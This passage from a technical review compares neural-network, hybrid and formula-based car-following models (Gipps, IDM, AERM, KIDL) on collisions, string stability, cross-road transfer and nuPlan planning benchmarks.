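In these tests, a collision is a gap below zero. Nothing in an ordinary network's arithmetic prevents a negative gap or a negative speed. If a car moving at 0.2 m/s receives an acceleration of −0.5 m/s² for one second, its speed becomes −0.3 m/s and it reverses toward the car behind. Most simulation programs probably replace negative speeds with zero, which stops the car from reversing but hides the error. An output unit that can't go below zero, like the sigmoid in the networks of Adewale and colleagues, prevents negative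 speeds.

The opposite error is harder to remove. If a network keeps predicting 0.05 m/s for a car that should be stopped 2 m behind its leader, the car touches the leader after 40 seconds.

A learned model can collide even if it has a formula to fall back on. Echaniz Soldevila (2017) trained Gaussian-process models on radar recordings of cars approaching traffic lights in Amsterdam for his master's thesis, *Car-following Model using Machine Learning techniques*. The models rely on the recordings when they contain similar situations, and otherwise return to an optimal velocity formula, in which the follower moves toward a speed that suits its gap. The best model had an error of 17.5%, compared with 18.6% for the formula alone, but it occasionally collided and the formula did not.

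Since the fallback covers situations without data, the collisions may well have come from situations with bad data. The radar didn't always detect the same part of a vehicle, so some recorded gaps were less than 1 m. Echaniz Soldevila found that this noise hurt the predictions most during braking. A flexible model trained on these gaps can learn that driving with almost no gap is normal. The journal version, *Car-Following Described by Blending Data-Driven and Analytical Models* by Echaniz Soldevila, Knoop and Hoogendoorn (2021), again reports that the combined model performs better than the formula alone.

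### Copying the follower instead of watching the leader

A driver who is braking now will probably still be braking a tenth of a second later. A network that receives the follower's latest speed and acceleration can therefore predict the next moment well while making little use of information about the leader.

Suppose a model computes the next acceleration as 0.95 times the follower's last acceleration plus 0.05 times the leader's current one. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the real driver matches the leader's braking immediately. If both brake at 3 m/s², the model has a large error at the first reading of a one-step test and none afterwards, because its input then includes the follower's recorded braking.

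In closed loop, the model has to start braking itself, without a driver having already begun to brake. Its acceleration is −0.15 m/s² after the first step and only −1.2 m/s² after a full second. It responds 1.9 s late on average, so if the leader slows by 9 m/s, the gap shrinks by 17 m.

Ross and colleagues cite an exact result for a similar case, in which a model learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item. In use, the model receives its own previous prediction instead, so one mistake can lead to many more. For a model with a 1% error rate in training and a sequence of 100 items, the result is about 29 mistakes on average, compared with one if the model always received the correct previous item.

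More data of the same kind doesn't remove the correlation, because the correlation is real. The recorded driver also reacted to things the model doesn't receive as input, such as brake lights further ahead, and the follower's own motion is often the best available sign of them. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) gives self-driving cars as an example of this problem, since their sensors differ from a driver's eyes and perfect imitation may therefore be impossible with any amount of data.

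There is little direct evidence of this failure in car-following. The shuttle models that received the follower's previous acceleration were at risk of it, but a high score alone isn't enough to tell whether a model has it. A simple test would be to replace a steady leader with a braking one, keep the follower's history the same, and measure how much the prediction changes.

### A line of identical followers

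A model can follow one leader safely and still cause traffic jams when many cars use it. If each car slows down by 5% more than the car ahead did, a 0.5 m/s dip in speed grows to 5.7 m/s after 50 cars. A test on one pair of cars would hardly detect the 5% difference.

Local stability means a single follower returns to its steady speed and gap after a small disturbance. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) explains that string stability, which concerns the whole line of vehicles, is the stricter requirement.

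For a model without memory, string stability depends on three slopes, measured in steady following. Let f_s be the change in acceleration per metre of extra gap, f_v the change per m/s of the follower's own speed, and f_Δ the change per m/s of closing speed. The line is string stable if

f_v² − 2f_s + 2f_v f_Δ > 0.

Suppose a follower's target gap is a fixed distance plus the distance it travels in 1.5 s. It accelerates by 0.1 m/s² for each metre of gap beyond the target and brakes by 0.5 m/s² for each m/s of closing speed. Then f_s = 0.1, f_v = −0.15 and f_Δ = −0.5, and the left side is −0.03, so disturbances grow even though the follower is locally stable. If the response to closing speed is 0.7 instead of 0.5, the follower is still locally stable, the left side is +0.03, and disturbances shrink.

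An engineer can read these slopes directly from a formula, but a network's slopes depend on thousands of weights, and an LSTM also responds to past readings. *On the string stability of neural network-based car-following models* (2024) provides a method for computing the slopes of networks with or without this memory. The method first searches for steady states, which are combinations of speed and gap at which the network predicts no acceleration. It then replaces the network with a smooth approximation and computes the slopes with automatic differentiation, which is also used in training to adjust the weights. When the researchers applied the method to one published MLP and one published LSTM, its results agreed completely with simulations of both.

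*A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models* analyzes a network trained on a language model's answers, with a penalty that keeps it locally stable. The network was string unstable in its steady states at every speed. The researchers then added a second penalty for string instability and tried different weights for it. The gap error was lowest at a weight of 0.6, where the network was still string unstable. At 0.9 it was string stable in every steady state, and a brief slowdown by the first car shrank as it passed back through a simulated line of 100 cars.

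Whether instability is a fault depends on what the model is used for. Human traffic is often string unstable, so a simulator of human drivers should reproduce that instability, but an automated car should not. The stability criterion covers only small disturbances, so it doesn't show whether a model can handle emergency braking.

### Driving on another road

Distribution shift comes from new roads as well as from the model's own actions. *UniTraj* (2024) tested networks that predict vehicles' paths and found that all of them became much less accurate on datasets other than the one they were trained on.

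*A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm* reports collisions for plain networks in a similar car-following test. The researchers fitted the IDM and a network to each of three freeway datasets separately, then simulated driving on all three roads. The errors below are weighted averages of the gap RMSE over the three roads.

| Fitted to | IDM, gap error | Network, gap error | Network, collisions |
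|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM, Interstate 80 | 6.2 m | 7.7 m | 149 |
| NGSIM, US-101 | 13.6 m | 8.1 m | 127 |
| highD | 11.9 m | 11.4 m | 249 |

The IDM had no collisions, but its error more than doubled depending on which road its parameters came from. The network had the lower error in two of the three rows. The IDM parameters that transferred best, those from Interstate 80, still gave a gap error 14% higher on US-101 and 37% higher on highD than parameters fitted to those roads. Formulas therefore also transfer imperfectly, but in this test the IDM only kept the wrong gap, whereas the networks also crashed.

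Models lose less accuracy when they are transferred between similar roads. When Abassi and colleagues applied their equations from one of the same two Californian freeways to the other, the share of variance explained fell by less than three percentage points. Both recordings show congested traffic and come from the same programme, so this result is little evidence of how well the equations would transfer to a German highway.

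### Learning from its own mistakes

A model can be trained in the situations that it creates, but this requires an expert who can say what to do in them. In DAgger, a method proposed by Ross and colleagues, the model acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation that came up, and the model is trained again with those answers added to the data. Under certain assumptions, including unlimited data, the total error then grows only in proportion to time. The method can't be applied directly to drivers filmed in 2005, because they can't be asked what they would have done if the gap had been 5 m shorter.

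*Rectify, Don't Regret* (Yadav, Bohn and Meisen, 2026) uses the recording as the expert. Its networks predict a car's path, including steering, over the next six seconds. During training, the simulated car follows its predicted path for a short time, and the network predicts again from wherever the car has ended up. The training program scores every prediction against the real car's path, so the network learns to return to that path. The program treats each new starting point as fixed. Otherwise, the network could reduce its error by changing an earlier prediction to make the next one easier, instead of learning to recover.

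This training made almost no difference when a network predicted all six seconds at once. When the network made a new prediction every half second, the training reduced collisions by 22%, 35% and 17% on three datasets. On the first, nuScenes, the ordinary network collided in 2.97% of cases with a single prediction and in 3.95% with frequent ones. It drove worse despite having newer information because each prediction started from a position that its own errors had shifted. The retrained network collided in 3.08% of cases with frequent predictions, so the training removed most of the added risk but not the roughly 3% already present with a single prediction.

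*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports a larger effect at a busy intersection in Frankfurt:

| Time between predictions | Collisions, ordinary training | Collisions, closed-loop training |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 2 s | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| 1 s | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 s | 14.0% | 5.8% |

Closed-loop training cut collisions by 79% at one second and 59% at half a second. Both studies involve steering and crossing traffic, so the percentages may not apply to following within a lane. In the tests by Yadav and colleagues, the surrounding vehicles replayed their recorded paths and couldn't react, which probably caused some collisions that real drivers would avoid.

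Even a long simulation can give each car little time to drift. *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections* (2026) simulates an intersection for 4,000 seconds, with a learned model controlling every vehicle. But each vehicle stays for only about 28 seconds, and a built-in formula drives its first few steps.

More varied training data can help without any closed-loop training. The networks trained on a language model's answers had no collisions on the three freeways, and this was true even of the simplest version, which had no stability penalties. Their training situations included gaps from 0.1 to 100 m, so they covered dangerous positions that recordings rarely contain. That suggests the plain networks crashed because of what they were trained on, not because networks can't follow safely. (Coverage may not be the only reason, since the researchers had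 also instructed the language model to drive safely.)

A reinforcement learning model learns entirely by driving in simulation and receiving rewards or penalties. The version in FollowNet received a reward for staying close to the recorded gap and a penalty for collisions. It had no collisions in about 12,100 test events, in which the LSTM had 343 and the MLP 464. However, its gap error was 36 to 99% higher than the LSTM's, although lower than the IDM's on five of the six sets of recordings. Such models can also transfer well between drivers. *Human-Like Autonomous Car-Following Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) fitted each of seven models to a single driver and tested it on 19 others, and the reinforcement learning model had the lowest error.

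Models trained on one road still crash on another. In *Dynamic Car-Following Model with Jerk Suppression for Highway Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Ma and Lai (2024) trained reinforcement learning models on NGSIM data and tested them on 1,881 highD events. FollowNet's highD test set is the same size, so these are probably the same events. The models had no collisions on NGSIM but an average of 15 on highD. The FollowNet LSTM, which was trained on highD, had 7.

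A better safety reward reduced the average number of collisions from 15 to 8.5. Limiting how quickly the acceleration could change, to make the ride smoother, then raised it to 43, which Liu and colleagues describe as a slight increase. They also widened the range of the leader's speeds in the NGSIM test. With the better reward, the models still had no collisions with a range of about 1.5 to 37 m/s, but some crashed at the next step, about 0.9 to 42 m/s. At 0.3 to 47 m/s, the worst result was an average of 46 collisions, almost the same as the 47 without the better reward.

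## Can a model keep the accuracy of learning and the safeguards of a rule?

The most direct way to keep a network from causing a crash is to check its output against a rule before the car acts on it. Gipps's safe speed would work as that rule, because the proof in the 1981 paper requires only that the follower's next speed is no higher than the safe speed. The proof holds whether a lower speed comes from the free-road formula or from a network.

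In the earlier worked case, a follower at 15 m/s is 20 m behind a leader at 12 m/s, and its safe speed is 12.1 m/s. If a network proposes 14 m/s, the rule overrides it and the car slows to 12.1 m/s. If the gap is 40 m, the safe speed is 15.7 m/s, so the car travels at the proposed 14 m/s. The network would control the car's speed most of the time, and the guarantee would hold under the same conditions as for the Gipps model. The published hybrids are less strict, and none has a comparable proof.

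### A rule that overrides the network

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *A Safety Control Method of Car-Following Trajectory Planning Based on LSTM*, combined an LSTM with a simplified Gipps rule and called the result Gipps-LSTM. (This is not the group behind FollowNet.) The LSTM proposes an acceleration every 0.1 s. Before using it, the program simulates an emergency in which the leader brakes at a fixed rate B̂ until it stops, while the LSTM controls the follower. If the two cars come to rest without overlapping, the follower uses the LSTM's acceleration. Otherwise the program ignores the LSTM for that step and brakes at

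B = v² / (2g + v_L²/B̂),

where g is the gap, v the follower's speed and v_L the leader's. This is just enough braking to stop right behind the leader. It is Gipps's stopping condition without the reaction time and the extra delay. A genetic algorithm set B̂ to 3.21 m/s² for the NGSIM recordings and 3.61 m/s² for a second set, which a drone filmed over a 200 m stretch of road.

Suppose the follower is travelling at 15 m/s, 10 m behind a leader at 12 m/s, and the LSTM outputs a deceleration of 0.5 m/s². With B̂ at 3.21 m/s², the leader would need 22.4 m to stop, so the follower has 32.4 m in which to stop. If the LSTM brakes at a steady 3 m/s² in the simulated emergency, it needs 37.5 m, which is 5 m too much. The rule therefore overrides the LSTM and brakes at 225/64.9, or about 3.5 m/s². After 0.1 s the follower is travelling at 14.65 m/s instead of 14.95 m/s, and the program repeats the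 check.

In simulations behind recorded lead vehicles, the LSTM alone collided in 108 of 1,029 NGSIM trajectories and 75 of 625 drone trajectories. Gipps-LSTM had no collisions in either set, which is strong evidence that the override works in ordinary traffic. But Chen and colleagues did not run the rule without the LSTM, so it is unclear what the LSTM contributes. They also give no gap error for the LSTM alone. Gipps-LSTM's gap error was 4.7 m on the NGSIM data used to calibrate it. Xu and colleagues got 5.2 m on one of the NGSIM freeways with a plain Gipps model and one set of parameters. The two groups may have selected different trajectories, but Gipps-LSTM's advantage in accuracy doesn't look large.

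The paper's headline 42.02% improvement in safety is an increase in average time-to-collision (TTC), not a reduction in collisions, and it comes from a different experiment. Nine simulated cars followed a leader that drove at 5 m/s, sped up gently to 10 m/s and slowed down again. The average TTC, counting only moments when it was below 10 s, was 2.9 s when all nine followers used the LSTM and 4.1 s when they all used the hybrid.

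This measure can also get worse when driving becomes safer. Suppose a car has TTCs of 2 and 9 s at two risky moments, which average 5.5 s. If a better model raises the second TTC to 12 s, that moment no longer counts as risky, and the average falls to 2 s.

The line of cars settled after 50 s with the hybrid and 75 s with the LSTM. The followers' average speed fell by only 0.8%, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the hybrid loses little efficiency. However, cars that follow a leader for three minutes have to drive at roughly the leader's average speed whatever model controls them, so this test could hardly have shown a larger drop.

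Comfort is probably a bigger problem, because switching between the two controllers can cause sudden changes in acceleration, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In the example above, braking jumps from 0.5 to 3.5 m/s² within a tenth of a second. In four simulated emergencies, with the leader braking at 3 to 6 m/s², the rule controlled the following car for about five seconds each time.

The override also has weaknesses that did not show up in these simulations. It assumes that the car brakes as soon as the program commands it, and it sets no upper limit on braking. It also compares only the two cars' stopping positions, which is the flaw that Lücken found in the original Gipps model. If the gap in the example is 4 m instead of 10 m, the rule makes the follower brake at 4.3 m/s². If the leader then brakes at exactly the assumed 3.21 m/s², the follower hits it after about two seconds, even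 though the calculated stopping positions don't overlap.

Blending the predictions of a learned model and the Gipps model is an alternative to switching between them. According to Mo, Shi and Di (2020), in *A Physics-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Car-Following Models*, Yang and colleagues trained a neural network and a random forest separately from the Gipps model, then chose weights for combining the predictions so that the resulting trajectories avoided collisions. A blend is smoother than a switch, but it can exceed the safe speed. With equal weights, a network speed of 14 m/s and a safe speed of 12.1 m/s give about 13 m/s. Weights that prevent every collision in one set of recordings may not do so in another.

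### Penalties for departing from a formula

Mo and colleagues use the formula during training instead of on the road. Their physics-informed network minimizes

L = α × (mean squared difference from the recorded accelerations) + (1 − α) × (mean squared difference from the formula's accelerations).

This resembles distillation with a formula as the teacher. A formula can supply an acceleration for any combination of gap and speeds, so the second term can include unrecorded situations. Mo and colleagues tried the IDM and three other formulas, but not Gipps. In one version they calibrated the formula first, and in another they adjusted its parameters while training the network. On NGSIM data, the combination was more accurate than either a formula or a network alone, especially when there was little training data, presumably because the formula then fills in most of what the recordings leave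 out.

A penalty is weaker than a hard limit, partly because it trains the network to output a value between the data and the formula wherever they disagree. If the recorded acceleration is −1 m/s², the formula gives −3 m/s² and the weight on the data, α, is 0.7, the loss is lowest when the network predicts −1.6 m/s².

Emergencies may also still be too rare to have much effect on the average that training minimizes. After training, nothing checks the network's output against the formula, whereas the Gipps safe speed would cap every output.

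*A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models* allows a direct comparison because its cross-road test also included physics-informed networks that used the IDM as their formula.

| Trained on | Collisions, plain network | Collisions, physics-informed | Gap error, plain network | Gap error, physics-informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM, Interstate 80 | 149 | 108 | 7.7 m | 9.3 m |
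| NGSIM, US-101 | 127 | 76 | 8.1 m | 7.4 m |
| highD | 249 | 162 | 11.4 m | 8.5 m |

The penalty removed about a third of the collisions, but the IDM had none. The penalty increased the gap error by 21% in the first row and reduced it by 25% in the last.

*IDM-Follower* (Wang and Feng, 2022) uses a similar loss to train a network that predicts eight seconds of the follower's positions at once. Wang and Feng added artificial satellite-positioning errors to NGSIM recordings of a city street with traffic signals and trained the network on the noisy data. The table shows the RMSE of the predicted positions against the original recordings.

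| Average positioning error | Network alone | 30% weight on the IDM | 70% weight on the IDM | IDM alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 m | 3.52 m | 3.52 m | 6.67 m | 5.75 m |
| 5.6 m | 6.13 m | 5.56 m | 10.99 m | 5.74 m |
| 10.5 m | 12.83 m | 11.79 m | 15.56 m | 12.86 m |

A 30% weight on the formula reduced the error by 8 to 9% when the data were very noisy and made no difference when they were cleaner. A 70% weight gave a larger error than both the network and the IDM at every noise level. Something probably went wrong in training, because the average of two predictions never has a higher RMSE than the worse of the two. There is only one result per setting, so how often this would happen is unknown.

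The formula's parameters also affect accuracy. When Wang and Feng used IDM parameters from another study, which fitted this street less well, the errors with a 30% weight rose to 4.04, 6.03 and 13.84 m. At the lowest and highest noise levels, the network would have been more accurate without the formula, because the penalty can carry the formula's errors into the network. Wang and Feng do not report collisions, so their results show a gain in robustness to noise but do not show whether the penalty improves safety.

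*RACER* (Li, Halatsis and Stern, 2023) drops the specific formula and penalizes only irrational responses. Other things being equal, a rational driver should not accelerate more because the car is already going faster, or less because the gap is longer or growing faster. During training, the program computes the slopes of acceleration with respect to speed, gap and relative speed, and adds a penalty whenever one has the wrong sign. The penalty constrains the direction of each response but not its strength, so the network can't inherit errors from a badly calibrated formula.

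Li and colleagues tested the network on cars using adaptive cruise control (ACC). They report no violations of the constraints and a lower error than a standard ACC formula, a plain network and a physics-informed network. The constraints are still penalties, so these results do not guarantee that the network will satisfy them in untested situations.

More importantly, a driver can respond in the right direction and still crash by responding too weakly. RACER's three constraints omit the further principles Jin lists for safe and human-like following, including a minimum gap in a jam, a time gap, and bounds on acceleration and braking.

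### A small network taught by a language model

The 2025 paper that tested the physics-informed networks also proposes KIDL, the small network described earlier that learned from a language model's majority answers. The prompt asked the language model for safe driving and physically possible accelerations but gave it few other instructions, because the researchers wanted its general knowledge of driving rather than their own rules.

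The researchers then added penalties one at a time. Averaged over the three freeways, the network trained only on the majority answers had a gap error of 6.3 m, about the same as the IDM with its most transferable parameters (6.2 m). Penalizing responses in the wrong direction, much as RACER does, reduced the error to 5.8 m. A further penalty for string instability reduced it to 5.6 m. None of these versions produced a collision.

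The penalties made the network imitate the language model less closely, raising the average difference between their accelerations from 21% without penalties to 34% with both. Yet the constrained network matched real drivers better than the language model did, with a gap error of 3.8 m compared with 4.1 m in 25 short simulations. The language model sometimes responds in the wrong direction, and the constraints apparently corrected some of those mistakes.

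KIDL's overall gap error is 10% lower than the best transferred IDM's, but an IDM fitted separately to each road has a still lower error of 5.3 m. KIDL came within about 1% of those separately fitted models on US-101 and highD, but its error was 14% higher on Interstate 80. That is impressive for a network that never trained on a recorded trajectory. However, the KIDL researchers did use the recordings to choose the range of situations for the language model, and they appear to have compared penalty weights on the same roads.

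KIDL has no formal guarantee against collisions, but it is small and easier to check than most networks. A program can search a fine grid of its three inputs (speed, gap and speed difference) for dangerous outputs. The researchers checked string stability in a similar way. An LSTM is harder to check because its output also depends on a history of readings, and no grid could cover all possible histories.

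Because of this simplicity, KIDL has no memory and only one driving style. It can't adapt to a cautious or impatient driver, and a simulation that used it for every car would lack the variety of real traffic.

### Readable equations and their flaws

Machines can also search for a formula directly. *NOVA*, the search by Abassi and colleagues, tried more than 10,000 combinations of simple terms on NGSIM data and selected

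a = −0.468 + 1.266 tanh(Δv) + 0.194 × gap/v,

where Δv is the leader's speed minus the follower's. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so drivers who follow this equation respond strongly to small speed differences but hardly any more strongly to large ones. If the speeds match, the acceleration is zero when gap/v is 2.4 s, which is the time gap that the simulated driver settles into. At 15 m/s, 20 m behind a leader at 13 m/s, the follower brakes at 1.4 m/s².

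The last term of the equation is never negative, so the follower can't brake harder than 0.468 + 1.266, or about 1.7 m/s², however close the leader is. From 15 m/s it would need 65 m to stop. The equation satisfies all three of RACER's constraints in every situation, which confirms that they don't ensure safe stopping. An engineer can find this problem in a minute by reading the equation, but would need many simulations to find it in a network.

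Abassi and colleagues extended the equation with different coefficients for slow and fast traffic, an index of each driver's aggressiveness, and a term for followers that are closing in on their leader:

3.197 − 3.223 tanh(TTC).

This term is close to zero when the TTC is above 2 s. It adds 1.7 m/s² of acceleration at 0.5 s and 3.2 m/s² just before impact. As printed, it therefore makes the follower speed up as a collision approaches. The term improved the fit to recorded accelerations, possibly because drivers with a very short TTC have often finished braking by the later moment for which the equation predicts acceleration.

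Crashes occurred in 3.5% of 30-second simulations with the simple equation and 44.5% with the extended one. Abassi and colleagues attribute the crashes to the training target, the acceleration 0.8 s ahead. But the simple equation had the same target, so the added terms are a more likely cause.

The researchers then added an override that brakes at 2 m/s² or more whenever the TTC is below 1.5 s. Crashes fell from 44.5% to 2.5%, and the speed error after 30 s fell from 8.9 to 5.3 m/s. This crude rule improved accuracy as well as safety because a simulated car that is about to crash is a poor prediction of a real driver who didn't crash. Some crashes are still expected, because braking at 2 m/s² can't prevent a collision if the follower is closing at more than 6 m/s when the override starts, even if the leader holds its speed.

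With the override, the extended equation also produced fairly smooth traffic. In a line of 13 cars, a slowdown by the first car grew by 6% by the time it reached the last. With the IDM it grew by 72%, although that IDM was poorly fitted. The equations apply only to freeways. On NGSIM's city streets, they explained 2% of the variance in acceleration.

### A formula that passed physical checks

Xu and colleagues built physical checks into the search for a formula. Their AI agent, which ran on GPT-5.6, proposed formulas over 16 rounds, using recordings from US-101, highD and a set of freeway entrances and exits. Among other requirements, each candidate had to respond in the right direction, have consistent units and cause collisions in no more than 5% of the held-out simulations from any of the three sources. The search produced the Adaptive Equilibrium Response Model (AERM), the five-parameter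 formula introduced earlier.

The checks improved accuracy as well as plausibility. When the researchers repeated the search without them, the best formula was undefined when the two cars had the same speed, and its gap error on Interstate 80 was 8.8 m, compared with 1.3 m for AERM. This search apparently found formulas that fitted the original recordings but did not generalize to other drivers.

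AERM's formula also provides a safeguard against collisions. Its response to the speed difference is k(v/s)(1 + s₀/s)Δv, where s is the gap. Because Δv is the rate at which the gap changes, this term without the factor (1 + s₀/s) would make the follower's speed proportional to the gap raised to the power k. With k = 1.39, the value fitted to the Waymo data, halving the gap would reduce the speed by 62%. The speed would reach zero no later than the gap does, so the follower could never hit the leader. The factor (1 + s₀/s) strengthens the braking, and the rest of the formula also slows the follower once the gap is shorter than s₀.

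This protection requires exact measurements, an instant response and unlimited braking. For a follower at 15 m/s with a stationary car 10 m ahead, the formula gives a deceleration of about 36 m/s², four times Jin's figure for an emergency stop. AERM had no collisions on any of the three external datasets, but neither did the Gipps model or the IDM.

AERM brakes more gently than the Gipps model when another car cuts in at the same speed. With the Waymo parameters, an AERM follower at 15 m/s brakes at only 0.9 m/s² when the cut-in leaves a gap of 5 m. The Gipps model, with a reaction time of 1 s and braking rates of 3 m/s², would brake at more than 3 m/s². AERM's response is more comfortable and closer to what real drivers do, but it leaves the follower too close for longer.

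### When the driver matters more than the equation

The performance of AERM and the models compared with it depended heavily on whether Xu and colleagues gave each trajectory its own parameters. The table shows the gap errors of AERM and the two main classical formulas.

| Data | Parameters | Gipps | IDM | AERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | separate for each trajectory | 1.72 m | 1.55 m | 1.41 m |
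| Interstate 80 | separate for each trajectory | 1.37 m | 1.41 m | 1.27 m |
| Waymo | separate for each trajectory | 0.67 m | 0.69 m | 0.52 m |
| Shanghai | one shared set | 9.64 m | 9.04 m | 8.99 m |
| Interstate 80 | one shared set | 5.17 m | 5.16 m | 4.80 m |
| Waymo | one shared set | 5.17 m | 5.57 m | 5.37 m |

With separate parameters, AERM, an AI-designed formula, beat its best competitor on the three datasets by 9.11%, 7.59% and 21.73%. That competitor was the IDM in Shanghai and the 1981 Gipps model on the other two datasets, where the Gipps model also did better than every other classical formula and four formulas from recent AI-assisted searches.

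With shared parameters, AERM had the lowest gap error only on Interstate 80. An AI-modified version of the IDM was slightly better than AERM in Shanghai, with an error of 8.80 m, and the Gipps model was best on Waymo. In Shanghai, replacing Gipps with AERM reduced the error with shared parameters by 0.65 m. Fitting Gipps to each trajectory instead reduced it by 7.9 m, about twelve times as much.

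Sharing parameters across drivers can hide the difference in accuracy between two formulas. Suppose two drivers travel at 10 m/s, one with a gap of 10 m and the other with a gap of 20 m. A formula with shared parameters assigns one steady gap to that speed, and the best choice is 15 m, which is wrong by 5 m for both drivers. If formula A adds an independent error of 1 m because it describes braking poorly, and formula B adds only 0.5 m, their total errors are √(25 + 1) = 5.10 m and √(25 + 0.25) = 5.02 m, so B looks less than 2% better. With separate parameters for each driver, the 5 m error disappears, and B's error of 0.5 m is half of A's 1 m.

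This applies only to formulas that are already reasonable. Three of the AI-discovered formulas in the comparison had shared-parameter errors of 26 to 268 m, and one of them produced collisions in 39% of the Waymo trajectories. Another contains neither the gap nor the leader's speed, so no choice of parameters could make it follow a car.

In *NOVA*, adding the index of driver aggressiveness raised the explained variance only from 31.3% to 31.6%. This does not necessarily contradict the finding, because the test concerned acceleration less than a second ahead, where a driver's preferred gap has little influence. In a closed-loop simulation, a wrong preferred gap affects the whole drive. The index also may reveal little about how closely a driver likes to follow, because it measures how much the driver's acceleration varies.

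The parameters also determine whether AERM smooths traffic or disrupts it, and its string-stability condition can be worked out by hand. With the values fitted to all the Shanghai drivers, small disturbances grow along a line of cars at 5 m/s and shrink at 20 m/s, while with the Waymo values they shrink at both speeds. A designer could therefore choose parameters for an automated car that prevent stop-and-go waves, but the car would not drive like the people in the Shanghai recordings.

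Xu and colleagues refitted AERM to each new dataset before testing it, so its accuracy with parameters from another road is unknown.

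## What does the evidence imply for automated driving?

Automated driving uses car-following models in four ways, and a model that suits one use can be useless for another. The car uses a model to control its own speed, where a firm limit on danger matters most. It also uses one to predict the drivers around it, where accuracy matters most. Engineers use models to simulate the traffic in which they train and test the car, and the simulated drivers have to react to the car as real drivers would. Regulators need a model as a standard for judging the car, and the people affected have to be able to read and check that standard.

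### Controlling the vehicle

The main public evidence on control comes from nuPlan, a benchmark with about 1,300 hours of recorded driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. A planner, the program that chooses a car's path and speed, drives a simulated car through the recorded situations. In the reactive tests, the surrounding vehicles use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) to follow one another and the simulated car. In the non-reactive tests, they replay their recorded motion.

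*PC-Diffuser* (2026) explains that the nuPlan score combines time-to-collision (weight 5), progress (5), speed limits (4) and comfort (2). Serious faults, such as causing a collision or leaving the road, then halve the result or reduce it to zero. A drive that gets zero for comfort but is otherwise perfect scores 14/16, or 87.5 out of 100.

In 2023, rule-based planners were clearly ahead of learned ones. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner et al., 2023) found that a planner built on the IDM drove well in closed loop, while planners trained to imitate human drivers did poorly. The IDM-based planner, PDM-Closed, generates several candidate paths along the middle of the lane with IDM speeds, simulates and scores each one, and drives the best. A hybrid version adds a learned forecast of the human driver's motion. The forecast matched the recordings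 better, but the car made exactly the same maneuvers.

The car-following formula explains only part of this success. *MDG* (2025), which proposes a learned planner, reports scores of 77.3 for the plain IDM and 92.1 for PDM-Closed in reactive traffic on Val14, a standard set of nuPlan scenarios. The 15-point difference presumably comes from generating and scoring candidates. *MDG* also marks PDM-Closed as using prior knowledge of how the benchmark awards points, so some of its lead may reflect a good fit to the test.

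Learned planners have since caught up on average. The scores below come from *ExecDiffuser* (October 2026), whose planner is a diffusion model like *FollowGen*.

| Planner | Type | Val14, reactive | Test14-hard, reactive | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.1 | 75.2 | 84.5 |
| Diffusion Planner | learned | 82.4 | 69.2 | 81.6 |
| FlowDrive | learned | 85.4 | 73.1 | 84.3 |
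| ExecDiffuser | learned | 87.1 | 74.6 | 85.6 |

ExecDiffuser has the best average, but PDM-Closed scores higher in both reactive tests shown. ExecDiffuser's lead depends on the hard scenarios with non-reactive traffic, where PDM-Closed scores only 65.1 and even the older Diffusion Planner scores 76.0. If ExecDiffuser scored at least 76.0 there, PDM-Closed has a higher average than ExecDiffuser over the other five tests.

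The nuPlan benchmark favors learned planners in some ways and rule-based planners in others. Two of the six tests use Test14-hard, a set of 280 scenarios in which rule-based planners struggle. But the reactive traffic uses the IDM, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper that describes nuPlan, warns that this may give an IDM planner an unfair advantage. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the IDM traffic with learned traffic, the learned planners' scores clearly improved. Neither kind of planner is good at everything. On InterPlan, a benchmark with more demanding interactions, ExecDiffuser scores 38.4 and Diffusion Planner 24.7.

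*Mosaic* (2026) reports that planners combining learned and rule-based methods are the most effective class on the nuPlan benchmark, and that adding a rule-based component to a learned planner raises its score substantially. Its own hybrid set records in both reactive and non-reactive traffic in April 2026.

Diffusion Planner still makes many mistakes that rules could catch. *PC-Diffuser*, which adds a rule-based safety filter to that planner, collects all 68 Val14 scenarios in which the planner collides, about 7% of the set. A planner can therefore average more than 80 points and still crash far too often for use on real roads.

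TIER IV, which develops the open-source driving software Autoware, is moving in the same direction. According to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, its published roadmap for Autoware 2.0 combines models trained on driving data with deterministic, rule-based safety systems. The plan suggests that engineers consider this combination sensible, but it doesn't show how well the combination works.

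### Predicting other road users

A safety rule that helps an automated car control itself can make it worse at predicting other drivers. For example, the Gipps model assumes that drivers want enough room to stop, so it predicts that a tailgater behind the car will slow down and drop back, but many tailgaters won't.

The evidence favors learned models for predicting human driving. In the vehicle-pair comparisons, they usually predicted speed more accurately than the Gipps model, and the nuPlan results are consistent with this. *Towards learning-based planning* finds that learned planners excel in open loop, where they only have to match the recorded human path, and notes that this task resembles ordinary motion forecasting. Learned planners have more trouble when they have to control the vehicle.

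Greater accuracy is useful only if it changes what the car does. An error of 0.5 m/s in the leader's predicted speed hardly matters to a car 60 m behind, but it may determine whether a merge is safe. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) shows how to measure this. It runs planners with learned predictions, perfect predictions and no predictions, then compares how well they drive. The comparisons between the Gipps model and neural networks measure only prediction error.

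Regulators already use a very simple prediction of how an approaching vehicle will brake. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on a motorway while a human remains available to take over. Under the text published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe, a lane change by such a system must not force a faster vehicle approaching in the target lane to brake harder than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 s after the maneuver begins, or 1.4 s after if the system has not seen the vehicle clearly for at least one second beforehand. The distance between the two vehicles must never fall below what the automated car travels in one second.

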